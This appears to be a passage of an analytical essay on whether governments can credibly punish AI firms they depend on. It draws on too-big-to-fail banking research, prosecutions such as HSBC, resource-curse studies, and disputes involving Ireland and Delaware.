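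Segal's company makes itself weak to collect aid, while a company that wanted to escape punishment would make itself hard to replace. Both act early to change what the government will later find best. In the game with a second supplier, D is 10 and B is 15, so the company only has to raise D above 15 to be safe from punishment. If it expects to gain 50 from an offence, it would be willing to spend almost 50 on raising D that far.

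An AI supplier could make itself hard to replace by storing an agency's records in a format that other suppliers can't read, or by buying the rival that would have taken over. It could also offer its service so cheaply that the agency lets its own staff go. Companies also sell cheaply to win customers from one another, so the one-dollar deals for ChatGPT and Claude don't prove any plan to become indispensable. A supplier that became irreplaceable by being good has the same protection as one that planned it, so intent doesn't matter to the official who later has to decide about a suspension.

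Governments raise D themselves when they tie their own money to the industry. *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms*, by the AI Now Institute, which campaigns against such support, lists direct investments in AI companies by the US government, tax breaks for data centres and help with foreign sales. Another example is federal backing for a $1 billion loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which is to power Microsoft's data centres. Most of these measures would give the government something to lose if the companies did badly.

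Public ownership would tie the public's finances directly to the company's. Blaze Media's *OpenAI wants to make its losses public property* (2026), a hostile opinion column, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI and other companies proposed contributing shares to a public fund so that citizens could profit from the industry's growth. In the game, suppose the public owns 10% of the company. A suspension that costs the company 100 now costs the public another 10, which raises D from 10 to 20. Since B is still 15, the second supplier is no longer enough to make the threat credible.

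The proposal would weaken the threat of a fine much less. A fine of 8 would reduce the value of the public's shares by 0.8, but the treasury would receive the full 8. A shareholding might also give the state votes, which it could use to change the company's conduct without any penalty. Whether the proposal weakens enforcement therefore depends partly on whether the shares give the state control.

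### Too many to fail, and perhaps too many to punish

David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, ruled out a bailout of the industry in November 2025. He wrote that the United States had at least five major developers of frontier models, adding, "If one fails, others will take its place." In effect, he argues that D is low because substitutes exist. Semafor's *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout* quotes both Sacks and the technology journalist Shakeel Hashim, who thinks a government backstop is less absurd than it sounds. Hashim reasons that if officials regard the race with China as existential, public money is the natural result.

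Sacks's argument covers the failure of one company but not of several at once. Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007), in *Too many to fail*, model this difference for banks. Two banks each choose one of two industries to lend to. If only one bank fails, the other buys it and runs it well. If both fail, the only buyers left are outsiders who would run the banks badly, so the regulator may prefer to rescue both. The banks foresee this and lend to the same industry, which makes them more likely to fail together. The regulator would like to announce that it will never rescue banks in a crisis, but nobody would believe it.

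A government could make rescues less attractive by taking much of the owners' stake in a rescued bank. In the model this works only up to a point, because owners with too little left to gain choose bad projects that benefit them privately. A bank's size also affects whether it copies others. A large bank prefers to invest differently from a small one so that it can buy the small one if it fails, while the small bank does better by copying the large one, which it could not buy. The paper cites some evidence that regional American banks followed the big ones into loans to poorer countries before the debt crisis of the 1980s.

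AI companies might be similarly safe from punishment if they all break the same rule. Suppose five companies each cause a harm of 15. Suspending one would cause a disruption of 10, because the other four would take its customers. Suspending all five would leave customers with no substitute and might cause a disruption of 300, far more than the total harm of 75.

Unlike Acharya and Yorulmazer's regulator, the government can choose one offender at random and suspend only that company. Each company then faces a one in five chance of losing 100, an expected loss of 20 for a gain of 5, so all of them would obey if they believed the threat. But the government may not carry out this threat, because the suspended company's customers would move to four rivals that break the same rule. If the harm comes from people using untested models, it would continue almost undiminished, so B for this suspension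 is close to zero. Only the wish to protect its reputation would then justify the disruption. With H at 5 and d at 0.7, protecting its reputation is worth about 12 to the government, which is just enough to outweigh the 10 lost to disruption.

Punishing one company could hurt others through their financial ties, even if they had not committed the same offence. Horowitz's *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, another opinion column critical of the industry, cites International Monetary Fund figures on fourteen deals since 2023. Together, the deals combined about $300 billion in equity investments with $650 billion in debt, based on $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue. AI companies invest in their own customers, who borrow to buy more computing from them. If a suspension stopped one company's payments, its suppliers and lenders would suffer too, and they may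 include the rivals expected to take over its work. The figures show how closely finance links these companies, but not how much a penalty against one would cost the others.

### When leniency is the better policy

A government may still be right not to punish. If the disruption is 40, the harm is 15 and there is little chance of influencing later behaviour, punishment would do more damage than good. Few people would blame the government for holding back if it had never made the threat.

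A settlement can do better than either choice. If the company agrees to end the harm in exchange for avoiding suspension, the public gets the full benefit of 15 with hardly any disruption. But the company must also pay more than the 5 it gained, or the next company will break the rule and wait for its own settlement.

For deterrence to work, a company must believe both that the government will punish an offence and that it will leave a law-abiding company alone. Kydland and Prescott suspected that oil companies in the 1970s were not investing in new sources because they expected price controls later. Taxing away "excessive" profits would not change past investments, but fear of such a tax would reduce future ones. Similarly, an AI company that expects to be targeted whatever it does has no reason to spend money on compliance.

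A government can make a threat credible by giving up the choice of whether to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone notices when a policymaker departs from them, and suggested that Congress could delay changes to economic policy rules by two years. A law that made suspension automatic would apply this idea to enforcement, but it would also force the government to suspend a hospital's supplier over a minor breach. Their proposal also allows changes in emergencies, and the company would surely call its suspension an emergency. A government can avoid these problems by banning something before people depend on it, as a law against building on a flood plain does. A regulator who refuses permission for a new model disrupts little if nobody relies on it yet.

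### What the game leaves out

The game treats the government as a single decision-maker who takes every loss into account. Suppose instead that the loss of 40 from disruption is split between departments, with 25 falling on the benefits office, 10 on the treasury and 5 on the regulator's own agency. A regulator who considers only her agency's losses would weigh the gain of 15 from punishing against a loss of 5 and punish, even though the state as a whole would be worse off. Her threat is credible unless the other departments can stop her. Divisions within government can therefore make enforcement more likely as well as less likely. A court that decides only whether the company broke the law may not consider the disruption at all.

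Officials also have careers to protect. Guriev's *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism* argues that governments hold on to badly run state companies because the bureaucrats in charge would rather hope for a recovery than sell and admit their own failure. An official who chose an AI supplier and dismissed the clerks could overlook the supplier's offences for the same reason, since punishing it would invite an inquiry into why the office had no alternative.

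No one knows D precisely, either. The company usually has the best information about how long a replacement would take, and it gains by exaggerating. If the government accepts the company's estimate of 40 when D is really 12, it will excuse an offence that was worth punishing. It may never discover the mistake, because only a real interruption, or a rehearsal of one, would reveal the true figure.

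In the game, the company cannot respond to punishment, but a real company can threaten to withdraw its service or move its investment abroad. That threat must also be credible. A company that would lose 30 in sales by leaving the country has little reason to leave over a fine of 8, unless it wants to deter other governments considering the same fine.

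## What does the experience with large banks show?

Governments have long threatened to let large banks fail if they lend recklessly and to prosecute them if they commit crimes. Bankers have had reason to doubt both threats, because the collapse of a large bank can cause other companies to fail. Economists have studied the first threat more precisely than the second, because they can tell from interest rates whether creditors believe the government would let a bank fail.

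### How an expected rescue lowers borrowing costs

Suppose a bank has a 1% chance of failing within a year, and that its creditors would then lose 60% of their money. They will want about 0.6 percentage points of extra interest to cover the risk. If they think there is a 75% chance that the government would step in and repay them, they need only a quarter of that. With p for the chance of failure, b for the chance of a rescue and L for the share lost without one, the extra interest is roughly

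$$s = p(1-b)L$$

The bank saves 0.45 percentage points, or $900 million a year on $200 billion of debt. Economists call this an implicit subsidy because the government has promised nothing and the subsidy doesn't appear in any budget.

The expected rescue also makes it cheaper for the bank to take risks. If riskier lending doubles the bank's chance of failure to 2%, its interest bill should rise by $1.2 billion a year, but it rises by only $300 million when creditors count on a rescue. Lending that brings in an extra $700 million would then look profitable to the bank, although it isn't worth the risk to society as a whole.

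Duffie, a Stanford economist, writes in a Hoover Institution working paper that in the years before 2008, creditors competed to lend to the largest financial firms at very thin margins because they believed the government would not let those firms fail. They reasoned that a failure would do enormous damage to the wider economy, and he thinks they were right. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers did fail, he writes, the authorities had no safe way to wind up a bank of that size.

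Nobody can observe b directly. One way to estimate the subsidy is to compare what large and small banks pay to borrow, but large banks may pay less for other reasons, such as having bonds that are easier to resell. Another is to compare two ratings that credit agencies have often given the same bank, one based on its own strength and one that includes the help they expect from the state. A third is to estimate the risk of insolvency from a bank's share price and debts, then check how much creditors charge for that risk.

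### Whether the subsidy shrank after 2008

After the crisis, governments required the largest banks to hold more capital and supervised them more closely. They also created resolution regimes, which are legal powers to take over a failing firm, keep its vital functions running and impose the losses on its owners and creditors. The Financial Stability Board's *Evaluation of the Effects of Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms* (2021) is the main official assessment of whether these reforms worked. The board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, had promoted the reforms, so it was partly evaluating its own work.

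Few large banks had failed since the reforms, so the evaluators relied on indirect evidence. They sent questionnaires to member governments, interviewed investors, reviewed earlier research and analysed market prices. They also compared systemically important banks with other banks, and countries that had adopted most of the reforms with countries that had adopted fewer. They warned that they could not always attribute their findings to the reforms, because interest rates were unusually low and other rules had changed at the same time.

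Banks had become sturdier. The Financial Stability Board (2020) reported in its draft findings that the capital ratios of the largest global banks had doubled since 2011. These banks were still complicated to wind up, with an average of over a thousand subsidiaries in more than 40 jurisdictions. Rating agencies in several countries had stopped assuming that the state would help banks, though they did not rule it out.

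The subsidy that lets large banks borrow at lower rates fell after 2012, and it tended to be smaller in countries that had gone further with resolution reforms. But it was still at least as high as before the financial crisis, and it tended to grow again during the pandemic.

Other economists found a much clearer change in the United States. In an early presentation of *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2019) noted that insuring big banks' debt against default cost more than before the crisis, even though the banks had more capital, which should have made lending to them safer. They attributed the increase to creditors no longer counting on a rescue.

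In the published version, which uses data from 2001 to 2022, Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025) estimate that wholesale debt, which banks raise from professional investors, costs the giant American banks roughly 170% more than before the crisis at the same risk of insolvency. The Australian National University, where two of the authors work, reports that the chance that the government would not bail out an insolvent giant bank more than doubled. The two results are consistent, because the extra interest in the formula above is proportional to 1 − b.

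They seem to contradict the Financial Stability Board, but the subsidy depends on the risk of failure as well as the chance of a rescue. The full price of the risk is pL and the bank pays p(1 − b)L, so the subsidy is pbL. The following invented figures show how the subsidy can grow even when creditors become much less confident of a rescue.

| Invented example | Before the crisis | After the reforms |
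|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure, as creditors see it | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Chance of a rescue | 80% | 50% |
| Loss without a rescue | 60% | 60% |
| Extra interest the bank pays | 0.024 points | 0.12 points |
| Subsidy | 0.096 points | 0.12 points |

Before 2007 investors thought a large bank was so unlikely to fail that even a near-certain rescue was worth little to them. The board calls the pre-crisis figures a potentially distorted benchmark, because prices at the time did not fully reflect risks. The better measure of a threat's credibility is b, which seems to have fallen a good deal in the United States.

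It has not fallen to zero. In *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis*, Hellwig (2021) criticises the board's draft for underestimating the remaining problems, including too little funding for banks in resolution and political obstacles to using the new powers. His criticism gained some support in 2023, when American officials protected even the uninsured depositors of Silicon Valley Bank and Switzerland arranged a publicly backed takeover of Credit Suisse.

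Still, governments had repeatedly said before 2008 that they would not save reckless banks, and creditors ignored them. Creditors began to charge banks more after officials had gained alternatives to bailing out a failing bank. In terms of the enforcement game, lowering the disruption cost had more effect than making a firmer promise.

### HSBC and "too big to jail"

In December 2012 the British bank HSBC admitted to American prosecutors that it had failed to guard against money laundering and had broken US sanctions. Drug traffickers had moved at least $881 million through the bank. HSBC paid $1.92 billion, about five weeks of that year's pre-tax profit, and accepted an outside monitor. Prosecutors did not charge any executives.

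The prosecutors used a deferred prosecution agreement, in which they file charges but postpone the case while the company pays, admits the facts and changes its conduct. If the company keeps its promises, in this case for five years, they drop the charges. In a non-prosecution agreement, they don't file charges.

An American law from 1992 was part of the reason for leniency. If a court convicts a national bank of money laundering, the bank's federal supervisor must open a hearing on whether to revoke its charter. Congress wanted to be tough on such banks, but the law also made a conviction potentially more disruptive, which gave prosecutors a reason not to seek one. Automatic penalties in general have this weakness, because officials who cannot soften a penalty may avoid the step that triggers it.

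Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee later obtained internal records of the case. Their 2016 report, *Too Big to Jail*, found that the Justice Department's money-laundering section had recommended prosecution, but the department's leaders declined because they feared it would harm the financial system. British officials had also warned Washington about the consequences of prosecution. The report is a partisan account of the other party's administration, but it draws on the department's correspondence.

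In March 2013 Eric Holder, then the US attorney general, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that some institutions had grown so large that "it does become difficult for us to prosecute them", because a criminal charge might hurt the national or even the world economy. In May he told a House committee that people had misconstrued his remark, and that his department could investigate and prosecute any bank.

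The US Justice Department then set out to show that it could prosecute large banks. In 2014 Credit Suisse pleaded guilty to helping Americans evade tax, and the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to breaking sanctions. BNP Paribas paid almost $9 billion, more than its net profit for the previous year. In 2015 JPMorgan Chase and Citicorp, a subsidiary of Citigroup, pleaded guilty to rigging currency markets.

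None of these banks collapsed, because American regulators let them keep their licences. New York's financial regulator did suspend BNP Paribas's dollar payments for a year, but only in particular lines of business, and the suspension started six months after the settlement, so customers had time to make other arrangements.

Holder's remark reflects a fear more than a fixed limit on prosecution. Prosecutors could convict a giant bank once they had agreed with its regulators on the consequences. It is less clear how much the conviction itself added to the punishment, since the fine is the main penalty for a bank that keeps its licence and its customers.

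### What the prosecution data show

In *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015), Brandon Garrett, a law professor who has built a public database of federal corporate prosecutions, counted 306 deferred and non-prosecution agreements between 2001 and 2014. Prosecutors charged employees in 104 of these cases (34%), for a total of 414 people, few of them chief executives. Most companies convicted outright were small, while large public companies more often got an agreement.

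This pattern could reflect prosecutors' fear of the disruption that convicting large companies would cause. But large companies also have better lawyers, run their own investigations and can offer more cooperation, which could explain it too. The data cannot separate these explanations, and they omit cases that prosecutors dropped without any agreement.

The figures on individuals are evidence against dependence as the explanation. If officials spared a bank only to protect the economy, they could still have charged its executives. Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, made this argument in a 2014 essay on the financial crisis, writing that he knew of nobody who claimed a big bank would collapse if prosecutors charged some of its top managers. It is hard to prove what a particular executive in a large organisation knew, and that probably explains much of the gap. Prosecutors may well face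 the same difficulty with AI companies, whether or not the state depends on them.

### Arthur Andersen and the bystanders

Defenders of these agreements say that convicting a company punishes people who did nothing wrong, and their usual example is Arthur Andersen. In 2002 prosecutors charged the accounting firm with obstructing justice after its staff had shredded documents about its client Enron, the bankrupt energy company. A jury convicted the firm, which then gave up auditing public companies. Most of its roughly 28,000 employees in the United States had never dealt with Enron. Three years later the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but the firm had already collapsed.

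The Andersen case is a strong reason for caution, since reversing a verdict does not bring back clients. But accounting firms depend on their reputation, and American rules bar a convicted firm from auditing public companies without special permission. Large clients had also begun to leave over Enron before prosecutors filed any charge, so Andersen might have failed even without one.

In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013), Gabriel Markoff looked for other examples and found no publicly traded company that failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010. This shows that many large companies can survive a conviction. It is weaker evidence that the most fragile companies could, because prosecutors who worry about bystanders would have offered those companies agreements instead.

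An agreement that spares bystanders can still deter if prosecutors are ready to revive the charges. The Justice Department did something close to this in 2015, when it revoked its non-prosecution agreement with the Swiss bank UBS over interest-rate rigging and UBS pleaded guilty. HSBC, by contrast, signed a second agreement in January 2018, a month after its first ended. The second agreement covered currency trading, although that misconduct dated from before the 2012 settlement.

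### A solvent company can still be unpunishable

Depositors can withdraw their money from a bank at once, but the bank's loans take years to be repaid. If enough depositors panic, even a sound bank runs out of cash. A criminal charge might start that panic, so the threat to prosecute a bank is closely connected to the threat not to rescue it. Prosecutors who charge a bank may force the treasury to decide the same week whether to bail it out.

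An AI company's customers cannot start a run of this kind, because they can cancel their subscriptions but can't demand back what they paid over the past three years. A criminal charge would therefore be less likely to destroy an AI company than a bank. But a suspension would still stop work at the benefits office in the earlier example, however much cash the company had.

Requiring more capital, the main remedy for banks, would therefore be of limited use with AI companies. It would help a company survive a large fine, and so make the fine easier to impose, but it would not give the benefits office another model to use. Economists also could not detect the problem from interest rates, because a rich AI company can borrow cheaply whether or not anyone expects the state to enforce the law against it.

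Some AI developers do resemble banks in one respect. They spend more than they earn and need new money from investors every year or so. If a penalty scared those investors off, a developer could run out of cash even if it kept its customers.

### OpenAI's "backstop"

Rescuing AI companies became a public controversy on 5 November 2025, when Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company wanted banks, private equity and perhaps the government to help finance its data centres. She described a federal "backstop", a guarantee that would lower the cost of borrowing and let the company borrow more against its chips. Large banks got the same benefit because lenders expected governments to rescue them, but the government would have granted OpenAI's guarantee openly.

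Friar withdrew the remark within hours, writing that the word "backstop" had muddied her point and that OpenAI was not seeking one. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "we do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters" and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. He said the company had discussed loan guarantees, but for chip factories in the United States. In October OpenAI had also asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip manufacturing to data centres and servers.

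The episode shows that OpenAI's finance chief saw the value of a guarantee, and that asking for one was politically damaging. It is poor evidence about what would happen in a crisis, because an administration can sincerely refuse a guarantee while the company is healthy and change its mind when markets are falling. People in Kydland and Prescott's example expect a similar reversal when they build on a flood plain, believing the government will later protect their homes even if it says it won't.

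The argument continued in 2026, with participants using the word "bailout" to mean different things. A loan guarantee or tax credit makes investment cheaper for a company that is still in business, while a rescue pays the creditors of one that has failed. Campaigners such as the AI Now Institute object to guarantees and tax credits partly because they give the state a stake in the industry. When Sacks ruled out a bailout, he meant a rescue. A government could keep his promise and still become more dependent on AI companies each year.

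### Would rivals buy the assets?

Sacks's view that other developers would replace a failed one has a good precedent in telecommunications. Global Crossing spent more than $10 billion on a worldwide fibre-optic network and went bankrupt in January 2002. A Singaporean company bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. The original shareholders lost everything, but the cables kept carrying traffic.

A failed AI company would similarly leave behind data centres, chips and trained models. If a rival took them over and kept the service running, the government would not need to save the owners. But chips lose value much faster than cables, and the engineers who maintain a model can leave before the sale is complete. The obvious buyers might also be short of money, as in Acharya and Yorulmazer's model of banks that fail together.

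Circular financing, in which AI companies fund their own customers, makes that more likely. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) gives the International Monetary Fund's figures for the 14 deals mentioned earlier: roughly $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, against $1.4 trillion in promised revenue.

Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of shares in a developer, which orders $15 billion of chips. A regulator then suspends the developer's model. The developer's shares halve and it cancels $9 billion of orders, so the chipmaker loses $5 billion on its investment and $9 billion in future sales from the same event. Stan (2026) reports in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* that the IMF calls this "wrong-way risk". About $320 billion of the debt sits with the firms that received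 the money, and a few of them account for most of the financing and the promised revenue.

The IMF became more worried about the AI boom between October 2025 and October 2026. In October 2025 its chief economist at the time said that a fall need not spread through the financial system because equity rather than loans was financing most of the boom, the Swedish business site Realtid reported in *IMF*. In April 2026 the IMF still thought the effect of circular financing on financial stability "appears modest currently". By October it listed an AI correction among three main risks to markets. The largest data-centre operators now account for 10% of the world's new investment-grade bonds, up from less than 1% in 2024, and an IMF official quoted in The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks* said that a correction "will affect the real economy".

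These warnings concern a general slump rather than a penalty against one company. The $1.4 trillion is promised revenue, and much of it would still be paid if customers moved to another developer that needed the same chips. But the deals make AI companies more like banks, because trouble at one can spread to others. Vamvakidis and Wu recommend capital requirements for banks that lend to the sector and limits on that lending. Such rules would also make enforcement easier, since officials would have less reason to fear that punishing an AI company would damage the banks.

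Even a successful sale of a failing firm to a rival can make the government more dependent on the firms that remain. In 2008 JPMorgan Chase took over Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual, and Wells Fargo bought Wachovia, which left the United States with fewer and larger banks. If one of five AI developers failed and another bought it, taxpayers might pay nothing, but the government would have one fewer alternative supplier if it wanted to punish the buyer.

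## Do states that live off one industry lose control of it?

An oil company whose payments cover the wages of teachers and police can, unlike a large bank, frighten officials while it is thriving. A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource or a few payers rather than from broad taxation. In 1970 the economist Hussein Mahdavy, writing about Iran, gave the term its modern meaning, using it for states that receive large payments from foreigners.

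In *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, Beblawi (1987) narrowed the definition to states where the money comes from abroad, only a few people are involved in producing it, and the government is the main recipient. In the Arab oil states of the time, 2 to 3% of the workforce produced and distributed the oil, which brought in more than 90% of budget revenue.

Writers on AI draw two conclusions from this research and often treat them as one. The first is that a rentier government answers less to its citizens. Beblawi argues that people who pay virtually no tax demand less say in politics. The second is that the government answers more to whoever pays it, which is the conclusion that matters for enforcing the law against an AI company.

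The better source for the claim about payers is the general model of taxation in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government* (Bates and Lien, 1985). The model shows that a government that needs revenue may defer to the policy preferences of the people it taxes so that they pay more willingly. Taxpayers gain more from this bargain if they can easily move their assets elsewhere. Beblawi is less sure that payers win. He writes that the few who control the income might use it to seize political power, but that the rulers might also take the income away from them.

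### The evidence from oil

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, ran the first careful statistical test of the claim about citizens. He used data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and scored each on a democracy scale from 0 to 10. In simplified form, his model is

$$R_t = a\,R_{t-5} + b\,\text{Oil}_{t-5} + c\,\text{Minerals}_{t-5} + d\,\log(\text{Income}_{t-5}) + \dots$$

R is the democracy score, Oil is fuel exports as a percentage of GDP, and the remaining terms control for the size of the Muslim population, OECD membership, and the year. The variables on the right side of the equation are measured five years before R, which makes it less likely that Ross mistook an effect of dictatorship for a cause of it.

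He estimated b at −0.0346, so a country whose fuel exports equal 45% of GDP, like Angola or Nigeria in the 1990s, would lose about 1.5 points. Mineral exports had a similar effect, but food exports did not. The loss was smaller in richer countries. If prospectors found a field producing $10 billion of oil a year in a country of 20 million people, the predicted loss would be 0.93 points at an income of $800 per head, but only 0.16 at $8,000.

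Ross also checked whether low taxes could explain why oil states are less democratic. States that raised more of their revenue from taxes on income, profits, goods and services were more democratic, and allowing for this shrank the effect of oil by 17%. So taxation may explain some of the effect, but probably not most of it.

The main challenge came from Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They suspected that a lasting feature of a country, such as its institutions before oil was found, might explain both its reliance on oil and its lack of democracy. Using data going back to 1800, they compared each country with itself over time, a method called country fixed effects that removes the influence of such lasting features, and found no resource curse. Ross had conceded in a footnote that oil lost its statistical significance in his own data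 when he used this method.

In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reran the challengers' models with the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Nobody produced oil before 1860, and as late as 1949 only four countries produced more than $100 worth per person. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the producers' rate. The question may still be open, since O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, find no robust long-run effect of oil income on three measures of democracy.

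Until the late 1960s, a handful of Western companies kept most of the profit from oil outside the West. Then the governments of the producing countries took over their oil industries. If Andersen and Ross are right, these governments became harder for citizens to remove just as they were gaining power over the companies. So even if oil makes a government harder to remove, that does not prove that the industry controls it.

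### What happens after the company has built the mine

Raymond Vernon, an American economist, explained the governments' growing power in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) as an "obsolescing bargain." At first, a company can choose between several countries and has skills they lack, so a government that wants a mine must offer good terms. Once the company has invested, it cannot take the mine away, and the government can demand more. Local people also learn the trade, so the company gets easier to replace every year.

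*The Twilight of Resource Nationalism* (Ostrowski, 2023) describes the nationalisations of the 1960s and 1970s as firmly reordering power between resource-rich states and the rest. They had other causes too. *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011) found that between 1960 and 2006 governments were more likely to seize oil companies when prices were high and political institutions were weak. An earlier version of the study, *Determinants of Expropriation in the Oil Sector*, attributes this to the commitment problem from the enforcement game, because the government cannot commit to leaving the company in private hands, nor the company to paying high taxes when prices rise.

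Companies can defend themselves against governments by recruiting allies or withdrawing investment. Chile nationalised two American copper companies in 1971. Kennecott had already built alliances at home and abroad and got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda had no domestic allies and got nothing, according to Eden, Lenway and Schuler's *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (2004). In Canada, oil companies defeated a national energy programme by moving their rigs out, cancelling new investment and enlisting the US government.

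Nationalisations also stopped in the mid-1970s and stayed rare through the 1980s, which seems to the economist Andersson to contradict Vernon. The objection may be weaker for oil, because by then most exporters in the developing world had no oil assets left to nationalise.

Vernon's theory fits worst outside mining and oil. *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (Kobrin, 1987) examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. Where the technology kept changing, bargaining power shifted to the host country very slowly, and the company could even grow stronger. Eden and her co-authors cite a similar finding from a study of carmakers in Mexico. The government was strongest before the companies came in, but the companies had more bargaining power once local suppliers and dealers depended on them. An AI developer that releases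 a better model every few months, and whose model runs in thousands of local offices, looks much more like a carmaker than a copper mining company.

### What an AI company can take with it

A data centre is the nearest thing an AI company has to a mine. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion, with $4 billion going to the building and its power supply and $6 billion to chips that last five years. It earns $3 billion a year after running costs, or $15 billion over the life of the chips. These numbers are made up, and I ignore interest for simplicity.

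Suppose an AI company can spend $4 billion on a data center building and $6 billion on chips, then earn $15 billion over five years before subtracting those costs. The company will build only if it expects the host government to take less than $5 billion of the earnings. After construction, the government could take $12 billion and the company would still keep the data center running, since $3 billion is better than nothing. But in the sixth year the company has to buy new chips for $6 billion, and it won't do that unless it expects the government to take less than $9 billion over the next five years. The government's lasting gain is the $4 billion that the company cannot recover from the building, and most of its leverage lasts only until the chips need replacing.

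The rest of the company moves more easily. A trained model is a set of files that the company can copy to another country within hours or days. Researchers take longer to move because of families and visas, but rivals abroad would hire them. The company can move profits by assigning its patents and software to a foreign subsidiary and paying the subsidiary to use them. When multinationals shifted intellectual property to Ireland in 2015, Irish GDP rose by about a quarter in one year, though employment grew only modestly.

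A region that hosts data centres and little else may be able to tax them fairly hard but have little influence over how their owner designs or sells its models. Bates and Lien's reasoning implies that a government that lives off the owner's profits is in an even weaker position, because profits are the easiest to move.

### Ireland's fight against €13 billion

Ireland is one state that depends heavily on a single industry. In August 2016 the European Commission found that two Irish tax rulings had given Apple an illegal advantage. It calculated that one Apple subsidiary had paid an effective tax rate of 0.005% on its European profits in 2014. The Commission ordered Ireland to collect up to €13 billion from Apple, plus interest. The €13 billion was about €2,700 per resident, or nearly two years of Ireland's corporation tax revenue.

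The Irish government appealed against receiving the money, and parliament backed the appeal by 93 votes to 36. Ministers argued that Ireland had applied its own law correctly, that companies needed certainty and that the Commission was intruding on a national power. A lower EU court agreed with Ireland and Apple in 2020. In September 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that ruling, and Ireland had to take the money.

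Ireland's legal argument was strong enough to win once, so deference to a large taxpayer doesn't fully explain the appeal. The appeal may also have helped Ireland raise revenue. Corporation tax receipts more than tripled between 2016 and 2023, though nobody can say how much of that Ireland owes to the appeal. By 2023 the tax made up about 27% of Irish tax revenue, and ten companies paid 52% of it, or about 14% of all Irish taxes.

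Apple paid in the end because the decision did not rest with the government that depended on it. Something similar happened with data protection in 2023, when Ireland's regulator was ready to order Meta to stop sending Europeans' data to the United States but did not want to fine it. A board of European regulators required a fine, which came to €1.2 billion. The Irish regulator's order could have disrupted Meta more than the fine, so a country that depends on large companies isn't always timid with them.

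Irish governments know how exposed they are. Since 2024 the state has put 0.8% of GDP a year into savings through the Future Ireland Fund. A later finance minister could draw on the fund if one of the ten companies left, and so would have less reason to give in to a threat to leave.

### Delaware's quarter of a million dollars

Delaware, which has about a million residents, gets more than a quarter of its general revenue from fees paid by companies that register under its company law. Most large American companies register there, though few have their head offices in the state.

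In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla, then worth about $56 billion. Musk told other companies to stay away from the state and moved Tesla's registration to Texas. A year later Dropbox was also leaving, and newspapers reported that Meta was considering it. Delaware legislators introduced Senate Bill 21 in February 2025, and the governor signed it five weeks later. The law makes it harder for shareholders to challenge deals between a company and its controlling owner, and limits which internal records they can demand.

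Delaware's franchise tax is capped at $250,000 a year for the largest public companies, so if a hundred of them left, the state would lose only $25 million, or roughly 1% of what it earns from company registrations. But legislators were afraid that a few departures would lead to many more. Bates and Lien argue that taxpayers have influence because they can leave, and Delaware's companies could leave with a shareholder vote and some paperwork.

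Dependence was probably not the only cause. CNBC reported that a law firm representing Musk and Tesla had helped write the bill, which looks more like lobbying than dependence. Some lawyers also thought the courts had become too hard on controlling owners.

Delaware also kept its powers over companies in general. In October 2025 its attorney general let OpenAI restructure only on certain conditions, including that the company stay under the control of its non-profit parent. OpenAI could not go ahead without her approval, which gave her bargaining power like the Mexican government's before the carmakers arrived.

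### The intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment

In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the resource curse to AI. They argue that states and companies invest in people largely because people's work makes them rich and powerful. Governments pay for schools and keep citizens reasonably content because governments live off what citizens earn. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that reason disappears, as it does for a ruler who can live off oil. Among other remedies, they propose building AI that makes ordinary workers more productive, spreading control of it widely, and strengthening democratic institutions before the change comes.

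*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, is broader and more pessimistic. It argues that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people to run. A government, for example, needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI replaces them one at a time, each for a sensible local reason, people lose influence even if no AI system tries to take it. These losses reinforce one another. A company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on changing the law, and a state that lives off taxing that company has less reason to object.

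How far governments come to rely on AI firms for revenue depends largely on how completely AI replaces human work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that businesses take decades to absorb a new technology and that more and more people will work supervising AI. If they are right, governments will keep needing their citizens' taxes for a long time. The US government still gets most of its revenue from individuals' income and payroll taxes, so it is far from being a rentier state.

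The analogy with oil is limited because the effect Ross found was weakest in rich countries. He notes that large oil discoveries had no discernible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States. Citizens who already have votes, courts and newspapers can use them to claim a share of the new income. Kulveit and his co-authors would reply that Norway still needed its own people to run the country.

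Beblawi's insistence that the money come from abroad raises another doubt about whether his argument applies to AI. If an AI company earns its profits mainly from customers at home, those customers must produce something to pay with, and the government can tax them too. Competition would also reduce the state's dependence on AI developers. Oil fields are profitable because they are scarce. If several developers sell models of about the same quality, prices fall, and most of the gain goes to the thousands of businesses that use the models. The state could then tax those businesses and do without any one of them.

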